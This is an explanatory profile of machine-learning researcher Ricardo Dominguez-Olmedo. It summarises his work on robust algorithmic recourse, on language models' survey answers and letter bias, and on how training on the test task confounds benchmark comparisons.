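# Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo: doctoral research from algorithmic recourse to language model evaluation

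## Doctoral training in Tübingen and first papers on algorithmic recourse

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo is a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. His first papers are about algorithmic recourse, which means telling people who were turned down by an automated decision what they could change to get a favourable one. Since 2023 he has worked mostly on language models and how researchers compare them.

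He published his earlier papers as Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and a newer one as Ricardo Olmedo. ML Anthology lists the newer paper under *Olmedo, Ricardo*, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Moritz Hardt, a director at the institute, also uses the shorter name on his web page. In November 2026 that page listed Olmedo among Hardt's current PhD students, with Bernhard Schölkopf, another director, as co-adviser. Olmedo was not on Hardt's separate list of former students, and his CSAuthors bibliography, which is under the longer name and runs from 2022 to 2025, contains no doctoral thesis. On this evidence he was still working towards his doctorate.

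Dominguez-Olmedo (2022) wrote a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, dated August 2022, with the same title as his first conference paper. The public record shows no undergraduate degree, and his own page lists papers but has no biography. His second paper acknowledges support for him from the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' profile *Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo* lists him in two departments: Empirical Inference, which Schölkopf heads, and Social Foundations of Computation, which Hardt heads. According to the Vector Institute's *Bernhard Schölkopf*, Schölkopf is interested in machine learning and causal inference (working out causes and effects from data), and has applied his methods to problems from biomedicine to astronomy. Hardt says he studies the scientific basis of machine learning and of decisions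 made by algorithms, "with a focus on social questions".

The two departments correspond roughly to two periods in his publications. His first paper, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021), appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Amir-Hossein Karimi and Schölkopf also co-wrote the second, *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), with Georgios Arvanitidis of the Technical University of Denmark. It appeared at ICML 2023. In June 2023 he posted a paper with Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner on the answers that language models give to survey questions, and his later papers are also about language models. A paper on legal annotation and another on training and evaluation followed in 2024, and both appeared at ICLR in 2025. He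 released two more in July and October 2025, the second with Prasanna Mayilvahanan, Thaddäus Wiedemer and Wieland Brendel.

### Recourse and causes

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse". An applicant who is refused may want to know what to do about it. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on this question in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, shortly before Dominguez-Olmedo joined the field. Their subtitle names two things that such research can offer, "contrastive explanations", which describe a similar applicant who would have got the loan, and "consequential recommendations", which set out the actions the refused applicant should take. The field is still producing dissertations, including Altmeyer (2026), *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, at Delft.

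Explanations and recommendations differ because features affect one another. A person who earns more will usually save more as well, so advice that treats income and savings as independent can recommend larger changes than necessary. Karimi's approach, which Dominguez-Olmedo adopted, handles this with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable arises from its causes. Each equation has the form Xᵢ := fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ represents unrecorded background factors.

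The 2022 paper uses a model with two features, income X₁ = U₁ and savings X₂ = X₁ + U₂. An applicant might have an income of 3 and savings of 4 (invented numbers, in arbitrary units). To predict her savings if she raises her income to 5, one first calculates her background factors from the recorded features, which gives U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 1. One then replaces the income equation with "income = 5" and keeps the savings equation, which gives savings of 5 + 1 = 6. A method that ignored the effect of income on savings would have left her savings at 4, and might have recommended that she save more as well as earn more.

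Write CF(x, a) for the outcome of this calculation, where x is the person's recorded features and a the action. The ordinary recourse problem is then

minimise c(x, a), subject to a ∈ F(x) and h(CF(x, a)) = 1.

Here c is the cost or effort of the action, F(x) is the set of actions open to this person, which excludes impossible ones such as getting younger, and h is the classifier, with 1 meaning approval. The goal is to find the action that requires the least effort and gets the person approved.

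### Why the cheapest advice breaks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imagine a bank that promises an applicant a loan if she raises her salary by a certain amount. By the time she does, the economy has got slightly worse and the classifier still predicts that she will default. The bank can lend anyway, in which case both sides may lose money, or it can refuse, which breaks its promise and wastes her effort. They conclude that the original advice should have included a margin for such changes.

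Their robust version of the problem demands an action that works for everyone in a small region around the recorded features. Let Δ be a change or error in the features of size at most ε. The region B(x) contains every person CF(x, Δ) whom such a change could produce, and the problem becomes

minimise the largest c(x′, a) over x′ in B(x), subject to a ∈ F(x′) and h(CF(x′, a)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x).

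The region also depends on the causal relationships between variables. In the income and savings model, a small rise in income also raises savings. Someone with slightly more of both therefore counts as a closer neighbour than someone with more income and less savings, who probably differs in some other way, such as having more dependants. The advice is an amount to add ("raise your income by 2"), not a target, so an error in the starting point carries over to the end point.

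Minimum-cost advice fails this test for every ε above zero. Informally, the cheapest action stops exactly at the boundary between refusal and approval, since going further would cost more. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the cheapest action also worked for all the neighbours. One of them starts slightly further back along a feature that the action changes. The action gets this neighbour approved, but only by bringing them to the point that the original person would have reached with a slightly smaller action. That smaller action would therefore have been enough for her, so the action she took cannot have been the cheapest.

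The theorem requires that cost grow with the size of the change, that background factors be simply added in each equation, and that a partial version of any permitted action also be permitted. The last condition seems the most questionable. For example, an applicant either has a degree or doesn't, and completing half of one may not help. The paper's experiments avoid this problem by treating actionable categories, including education, as continuous.

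### Computing robust advice

For linear models the remedy is short. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves when the total ⟨w, x⟩ reaches a threshold b. If the causal equations are linear as well, the unluckiest neighbour in B(x) falls short of the expected total by ε‖Jᵀw‖\*. The matrix J records how changes in the features carry through the causal equations once the person has acted. The star marks the dual norm, which is ordinary length again if ε measures ordinary length. Robust advice for threshold b is therefore the same thing as ordinary advice for the higher threshold

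b′ = b + ε‖Jᵀw‖\*.

Any existing method for finding recourse can then produce robust recourse, with the stricter threshold in place of the real one.

In a constructed example with two independent features, J drops out. The weights are (3, 4) and the threshold is 20. An applicant at (2, 2) scores 3×2 + 4×2 = 14, which is 6 points short. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so moving straight towards the boundary raises her score by 5 points per unit of length. The shortest step that reaches the threshold therefore has length 6/5 = 1.2 and takes her to (2.72, 2.96).

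If her features can be off by a distance of up to 0.5, then in the worst case her true features are (1.7, 1.6). The same step would take her to (2.42, 2.56), which scores 17.5, and the bank would refuse her again. The robust threshold is 20 + 0.5×5 = 22.5, so she needs 8.5 points instead of 6, and the step grows to 8.5/5 = 1.7. From the worst starting point, that step brings her to a score of exactly 20. To be certain of approval, she needs a step that is 0.5 longer, or about 42% more effort.

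This example measures effort as straight-line distance, but the experiments in the paper add up the absolute changes in all the features. On that measure, the applicant would change only the second feature, because it earns more points per unit. The change would be 1.5 for ordinary advice or 2.125 for robust advice.

Neural networks allow no such shortcut, so the paper gives a search procedure for them. An inner loop looks for the neighbour in B(x) for whom the current advice works worst. If the classifier approves even that neighbour, the search stops and returns the advice. Otherwise, an outer loop adjusts the action to lower a weighted sum of its cost and a penalty that grows the further the classifier is from approving, keeps the action within the permitted set, and starts again. The weakness is that the inner loop moves towards a worst case in small steps and can get stuck at a local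 maximum, so it may miss the neighbour for whom the advice fails. The paper states that the procedure carries no guarantee.

Robust advice does not always exist. The paper constructs a classifier that approves people in stripes narrower than the region of uncertainty, so everyone can reach a stripe but nobody can be sure of staying inside it. If the causal equations and the classifier are both linear, however, robust advice exists for everyone who can change at least one feature without limit, except in special cases where that feature has no net effect on the score.

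### Who pays for the slack

So far, the applicant has to make all the extra effort that robustness requires. The paper proposes changing how the decision-maker trains the classifier, and the constructed example shows why that could help. Suppose the applicant can change only the first feature, which has weight 3. She would have to change it by 6/3 = 2 under ordinary advice and by 8.5/3, or about 2.83, under robust advice. The extra 0.83 covers possible errors in both features, including the one she cannot change. If the classifier put no weight on the second feature, the safety margin would shrink to 0.5×3 = 1.5 points and the extra effort to 0.5.

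Their regulariser, the Actionable Locally Linear Regularizer (ALLR), builds on this. During training, it adds a penalty with two terms to the usual measure of error. The first term grows when the classifier's output bends sharply near the training data, which pushes the classifier towards behaving like a linear one over short distances. The second grows with the classifier's sensitivity to features that people cannot change. Training with this penalty makes the classifier somewhat less accurate, and the bank bears that loss.

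The experiments cover five datasets. Three come with causal models: the COMPAS records on reoffending, the Adult demographic data, and a partly synthetic loan dataset. For the other two, South German Credit and a set of prison records from North Carolina, Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors treated the features as independent. They trained logistic regression, which is linear, and neural networks on each dataset. They put the features on a common scale, so that ε is measured in standard deviations. In the Adult data, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to 1.36 years of age.

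The first experiment measured the smallest change in a person's features that would make minimum-cost advice fail, which was between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶. In the Adult data, even a change of 10⁻² is only about seven weeks of age, so the defect is practical as well as theoretical.

Robust advice held up much better. For logistic regression, the search never found a spoiling change inside the radius ε, and those it did find lay just outside, so the advice required hardly any unnecessary effort. For neural networks, the method worked at ε of 0.001 and 0.01, but some advice still failed at 0.1 and 0.5. The evidence for networks is also weaker than the proof available for linear models, because "robust" here means only that one standard attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, found no spoiling change.

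With ALLR in training, the share of people for whom the method found robust advice at ε = 0.1 rose by up to 100%. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and did not fall on three of the five datasets. Following the advice generally took similar or less effort than under ordinary training. The paper reports this effort only in relative terms, so it can't be converted into months of work or sums of money. Training on changeable features alone also made robust advice easier to find, but often produced a poor classifier. A rival regulariser by Alexis Ross and colleagues gave advice that took little effort to follow, but it was generally less effective than ALLR at making robust advice possible.

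These are good results for a penalty with two terms, but they establish less than the bank example suggests. The guarantee covers changes in the person but not a bank retraining its classifier while the applicant is working to earn more, a problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors leave to other work. It also assumes that the causal model is known, whereas for COMPAS and Adult they took the causal graph from earlier research and fitted the equations themselves. In COMPAS, the only feature a person may change is the number of prior offences, which may only go down, and nobody can undo past offences. The dataset tests the algorithm well enough, but it provides little evidence of whether the advice would be useful to a defendant.

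### Distances that follow the data

The 2022 paper examines whether advice will still work after a small disturbance. The 2023 paper addresses a different weakness: the shortest route to approval may pass through combinations of features that hardly any real person has.

Many researchers assume that real data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible feature values. Others had estimated such manifolds from data alone, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derive one from a structural causal model. The model's equations map each setting of the background factors U to one set of features X. If the equations are smooth, and each feature responds to its own background factor without levelling off or repeating a value, then the possible feature values form a smooth manifold, and each point on it corresponds to exactly one setting of the background factors.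 Actions also yield manifolds. For example, the outcomes one person could reach by changing two features form a two-dimensional surface.

With ordinary continuous background factors the manifold of all possible people has as many dimensions as there are features, so the surface by itself rules out very little. The notion of distance does most of the work. The authors multiply the local metric, the rule for measuring short steps, by

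λ(x) = (α·p(x) + β)^(−2/d),

where p(x) is the density of the data at x, d the number of features, and α and β are positive constants that the user chooses. A step through thinly populated territory counts as long and a step among many similar people counts as short. The distance between two people is the length of the shortest path under this rule, and such a path tends to bend towards places where real people are.

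A counterfactual explanation usually identifies the nearest person whom the classifier would approve, and the new distance changes who counts as nearest. The paper offers two forms. The first keeps the causal equations fixed and searches over background factors to find different circumstances that would have led to approval. The second, recourse proper, searches over actions and measures distance along the surface of outcomes that the person being classified can reach.

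The experiments covered both forms on Adult and COMPAS, again with logistic regression and neural networks. For recourse on Adult with the linear classifier, Karimi's earlier method recommended changes with an average length of 1.49. The version of the new method that measures short steps in the recorded features recommended changes about 6% longer, at 1.58, but reduced the distance along the causal manifold from 4.05 to 1.32. On COMPAS with the same classifier, that distance fell only from 2.63 to 2.27.

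Since the new method minimises that distance, its lead on this measure was expected. A fairer check uses a second manifold, estimated from the data without the causal model. For recourse, the new method also did better on this check in every setting (on Adult with the linear classifier, 1.09 against 2.68). For counterfactual explanations, the results were mixed. One of its two versions scored 2.77 on COMPAS with the linear classifier, worse than the 2.47 of the simplest older method, which does not take the data manifold into account.

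A further assumption is that a given person can actually cross a densely populated region of the data. The authors defend this for social and economic data by arguing that people change jobs and incomes all the time, so a snapshot of the population contains some information about which changes are feasible. That seems plausible for income, but neither experiment involved asking anyone to follow the advice.

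### Terms for the later work

The classifiers in these papers take a few numbers about a person and return a yes or a no. From June 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo's research is on language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks. Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Large language models learn from vast amounts of data and can generate "natural language at scale", according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026).

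A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It might be a thousand multiple-choice law questions, scored by the share answered correctly.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task. For example, a developer could train a general model for a few more hours on court opinions that lawyers have labelled. The effect lasts because the training changes the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, which instructions typed into a chat window don't change.

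## Why language models' survey answers can mislead

Opinion surveys are an easy way to study a language model. Experts have already worded the questions, thousands of people have answered them, and multiple-choice questions fit in a prompt, the text a user gives the model. Some researchers have used surveys to find out whose views a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Other researchers hope to survey models instead of people, because surveying people is slow and expensive.

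The strongest early evidence for using models in this way came from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). For each respondent to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, the researchers wrote a short first-person description giving the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other details. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The researchers called the simulated voters a "silicon sample".

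GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among the real respondents. Its prediction matched the person's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised the 2020 result. The predictions were poor for independents who leaned towards neither party (53% correct in 2020) and almost perfect for strong partisans. The descriptions included party and ideology, which must have made the task much easier. The result was still impressive, because GPT-3 hadn't been trained to predict votes.

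### Census questions for 43 models

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examined the practice of treating a model's survey answers as the views of a population. It appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The researchers used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, education, health insurance, disability, work and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

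A model has no sex or income, so survey questions about them have no correct answer for it. Researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose each one.

The 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, included GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3. The rest, including GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama, were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow instructions, in some cases using human ratings.

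The researchers obtained the probabilities using the method of Santurkar and colleagues. Each prompt contained a question, its possible answers labelled A, B and so on, and the word "Answer:". They recorded the probability that each letter would come next, ignored all other continuations, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave "A" a probability of 0.24 and "B" 0.06 on a question with two answers, the rescaled answer would be 80% A and 20% B.

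They measured how evenly a model spread its answers by normalised entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k,

where k is the number of possible answers and pᵢ the probability of answer i. H is 1 when every answer is equally likely, which is called uniform answering, and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. For the comparison with the census they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/cᵢ), where cᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the distributions move apart. They also calculated each model's divergence from uniform answering, to see whether it was closer to that or to the census.

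At first they kept the answers in the census's own order. People's answers vary much more on some questions than on others. For example, people divide almost evenly on sex, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of a given base model's answers was about the same for both questions. It depended mainly on the model's size, and larger models spread their answers more evenly. This suggested that the content of the questions had little effect on the answers.

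### The pull of the letter A

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the labels. They defined A-bias as

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the average probability of the letter A when the answers appear in every possible order. (For questions with more than six answers they tried at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models, which charge for each query, at most 50.) A model that ignored the labels would score 0. On a two-answer question, a model that always chose A would score 0.5.

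All the models had substantial A-bias. Those with up to a few billion parameters chose A almost every time, and instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. One possible cause is that "A" often begins an English sentence. When the researchers relabelled answer B as "I", another common first word, the small models favoured "I" instead. Less familiar labels such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters, but the models' choices then depended more on an answer's position in the list. The paper also suggests that small models have not learned to handle multiple-choice questions. Differences in how well models are prepared for such questions can also distort benchmark rankings.

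The order of answers affects people as well, so the models could be imitating a human habit. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, using nine models and 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. No model reproduced the human pattern for all five biases they studied. All nine also changed their answers in response to typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't noticeably affect people's answers.

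Survey researchers deal with order effects by shuffling the answers, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the same. In the question about sex, a model might put a probability of 0.8 on "A" whichever answer is listed there, which is an A-bias of 0.3. Its answers would suggest a population that is 80% male when "male" comes first and 80% female when "female" does, with a normalised entropy of 0.72 in either order. Averaging over both orders gives each sex a probability of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1, because the model's probabilities depended only on the letter.

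Shuffling does not produce this result for every model. Suppose another model, asked about giving birth, gives "no" a probability of 0.95 when it is answer A and 0.65 when it is answer B. The average is 0.8, so "no" is still its more likely answer after shuffling.

The base models behaved like the first example. After shuffling, their normalised entropy was about 1 for every question and every size of model. The effect of size disappeared, so it had come from the labels and their order. Instruction-tuned models varied much more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more even than people's. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in the larger models, and all the tuned models were still closer on average to uniform answering than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human data, but it was closer to the census than to uniform answering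 on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### Why some groups seem better represented

Suppose a model answers every question 50/50, and a researcher wants to know which of two groups it represents. On two yes-or-no questions, 55% and 40% of the first group say yes, compared with 90% and 15% of the second. Santurkar and colleagues score alignment as 1 minus the average distance between the model's and the group's answer distributions. For a yes-or-no question, that distance is the difference in the share saying yes. The model is off by 0.05 and 0.10 for the first group, so its alignment with that group is 0.925. It is off by 0.40 and 0.35 for the second, so its alignment there is 0.625.

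The model therefore seems to represent the first group much better. But if everyone in the second group changed their mind, so that 10% and 85% said yes, the model's score for that group would still be 0.625. The score depends on how evenly a group is divided, regardless of which answers it favors.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real census data, where models appeared most aligned with whichever subgroups had the highest entropy. They repeated the analysis on the Pew questions and on about 2,300 questions from international surveys, using the earlier studies' alignment measures, and again found a roughly linear relationship between entropy and alignment.

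This gives a different explanation for some of the findings of Santurkar and colleagues. They reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models overall represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. On the Pew questions, the groups that base models matched best gave the answers closest to uniform within their categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people gave the answers furthest from uniform for age and marital status. The differences in alignment were also often small. For example, ada, an OpenAI base model, scored 0.822 for moderates and 0.791 for the very liberal.

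Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they changed the order of the answers. That check could not have revealed this problem, because the relationship between a group's entropy and its alignment score appears whether or not the answers are shuffled. Shuffling matters more when comparing models, because it removed most of the differences between them.

The entropy argument does not explain every result. Santurkar and colleagues also found an instruction-tuned model that gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is about as far from uniform as possible. Before shuffling, three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also departed from the entropy pattern on the Pew questions. A high alignment score is therefore not sufficient evidence that a model represents a group's opinions, but some models may still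 have political leanings.

The second use of surveys, replacing human respondents with models, needed a separate test. Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3 real information about each person, but they also suggested that researchers could use models before, or without, collecting human data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore started from a blank census form and had each model fill it in one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. They generated 100,000 forms per model (500 for GPT-4) and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. The classifier was more than 90% accurate for every model, and at least 99% accurate when they repeated the test with the election survey that Argyle's team had used.

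This is a demanding test, since a few implausible combinations of answers can reveal that a model filled in a form even if the overall percentages are about right. It also does not contradict Argyle's main result, because a model may be good at guessing one missing answer from the rest of a person's answers and still be bad at generating answers for a whole population.

### Other ways of asking

The findings concern one method and models that are now old. The researchers tried eight other prompt styles, including the interview format that Argyle's team used, and the results hardly changed. But they could afford to test these styles only on models with publicly available weights, and they still took each answer from a single letter.

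*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that the probabilities an instruction-tuned model assigns to answer letters often disagree with the answer it gives in text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, sampled repeatedly, gave the same answer 200 times in a row, but correctly described a 70/30 split when asked for the whole distribution. Free text may work better for some purposes. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a method developed by the consultancy PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive converts written answers into ratings by comparing them with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, it ranked people's intentions to buy at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice. Answers about such products may be easier to simulate than answers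 about politics.

### Can newer simulations avoid the problem?

Fine-tuning on survey results is the most direct remedy. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups, and tested them on other Pew surveys. They measured the distance between predicted and actual answers and included uniform answering as a baseline, which makes it easy to check the objection against their results.

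| Method | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform answering | 0.178 |
| Prompting without fine-tuning | 0.138 to 0.209 |
| Fine-tuning on survey data | 0.094 to 0.106 |
| Two samples of the same people | 0.031 |

Prompting was sometimes worse than ignoring the question. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between uniform answering and the best achievable score, and it also worked on questions from a different survey organisation.

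The results for separate groups are more informative. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B was much closer to moderates (0.151) than to the very conservative (0.208), as expected from the entropy argument. Fine-tuning removed most of this gap, with figures of 0.094 and 0.107. Suh and colleagues also found that, for education groups, naming a different group in the prompt changed the predictions in the right way after fine-tuning but not before.

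These models escape the objection at least in part, but they do so because the researchers trained them on how each group answers. We therefore learn little from their success about whose opinions the original models reflected, which is what surveys of models were meant to measure.

It is also uncertain how much such a model learns about a particular population. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on answers from the World Values Survey. For one version of Llama 3, this raised the average similarity to human answers from 0.613 to 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they put the wrong country in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.786. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions. The predictions also varied less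 between countries than the real answers did, and Cao and colleagues advised against using even the fine-tuned models as substitutes for surveys.

Newer models can do better without fine-tuning if they have enough information about real people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 participants in a 2025 Baltimore survey, including their answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted answers to 22 questions planned for 2026, and the researchers registered the predictions before anyone had answered. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Uniform answering could not have produced this correlation, because it gives every question the same average on the study's 0-to-1 scale.

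GPT-4.1 erred in the opposite direction. Its simulated people agreed with one another too much, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 in the real survey. The Pew Research Center found similar problems with synthetic respondents based on real individuals. These respondents estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

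Shuffling the answers would not correct this kind of error. In Baltimore, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours. Bafna and colleagues then surveyed 1,161 people and found that the figure was 37.5%. They recommend using simulation only to choose which questions to ask people.

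## Comparing language models after equal preparation

A model that tends to pick the answer labelled "A" will do badly on a multiple-choice medicine test even if it learned plenty of medicine in training. A model that learned no more medicine can outscore it if its training included more multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much such differences in preparation distort comparisons between models. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner, Moritz Hardt* (2025).

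The paper studies training on the test task, which means training on data that resembles a benchmark's task. This is different from training on leaked test questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions. One developer trains a model on web pages, one of which happens to contain 200 of the questions with their answers. The model can memorise those answers without learning any chemistry. Another developer uses none of the benchmark's questions but trains a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams. That model hasn't seen the answers, but it has learned to read the options and reply with a letter. Both models may outscore one that learned just as much chemistry from ordinary text.

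Researchers agree that test questions don't belong in training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt consider training on the kind of task a test measures acceptable, or at least unavoidable, since developers want their models to be good at the tasks people set them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling the two practices "contamination" and "biased overtraining", but treats both as cheating.

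### Older and newer models at equal compute

The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step mathematical word problems. They split the models at November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to mention practices that might count as training on the test task. For example, the developers of Qwen put instruction data into the main training run, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

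Newer models might also do better simply because their developers spent more on training. The paper therefore estimates each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its main training run, as 6 × parameters × tokens (words or parts of words in the training text). It then fits the regression

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, from 0 to 1, and C is training compute. The score from guessing is r, which is 0.25 on MMLU. Accuracy stays at that level until log C reaches cₑ and then rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is random variation. The quantity of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

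For example, take the invented values α = 0.2 and cₑ = 22, with logarithms to base 10. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.2×1 = 0.45 on MMLU. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 0.523.

In the real data, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap of about half a percentage point on each benchmark was not statistically significant.

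Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors gave every model more training on the test task because they doubt that anyone can detect or forbid such training. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The result concerns how well models perform for a given amount of training compute, so newer models may still be better overall. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning. Newer models can also take less compute to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters.

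A gap that is not statistically significant could still be real. In a related regression in the paper's appendix, the standard error of the remaining gap was 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The data rule out all but a small lead on MMLU, but a lead of about six points in either direction is still possible on GSM8K.

### Practice or memorised answers?

Two further experiments tested the explanation. In the first, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each larger one on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger gaps than those between the newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced the difference to about 0.6 points on each benchmark. The correction can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on task data.

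The second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format, in which researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each possible answer, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data almost removed both gaps. Putting MMLU into cloze format also removed the newer models' lead on that test.

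Memorised answers would probably have helped in either format, so leaked questions are unlikely to be the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but the paper finds little evidence that they had more knowledge than older models trained with similar compute.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on five other benchmarks, without adapting the practice data to them. The correction worked less well on some of these.

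| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained significant. The paper suggests that the practice data were too different from these tests. For instance, MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but the method offers no independent way to tell when the practice data are similar enough to a test, so one can always blame the data for a gap that survives fine-tuning.

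The study's models date from 2021 to mid-2024. Some of the benchmarks are also dated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", so it can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On MMLU, small models do no better than guessing, and accuracy begins to rise only above a certain amount of training compute. Researchers call this emergence, meaning that an ability seems to appear suddenly with scale and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models' scores.

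Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier suggested that such sharp improvements appear because accuracy is too crude a measure. Accuracy doesn't change if a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but still picks a wrong one. They proposed measures such as the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on MMLU and still found a sharp improvement at about the same scale.

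Practice had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the older models in stages and at each stage estimated cₑ, the amount of compute at which accuracy rises above guessing. Without fine-tuning, cₑ was 1.3×10²² operations, about the scale of Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, it fell to 5.6×10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M, so models beat guessing with about one twenty-third of the compute. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered cₑ from 2.2×10²² to 1.3×10²¹.

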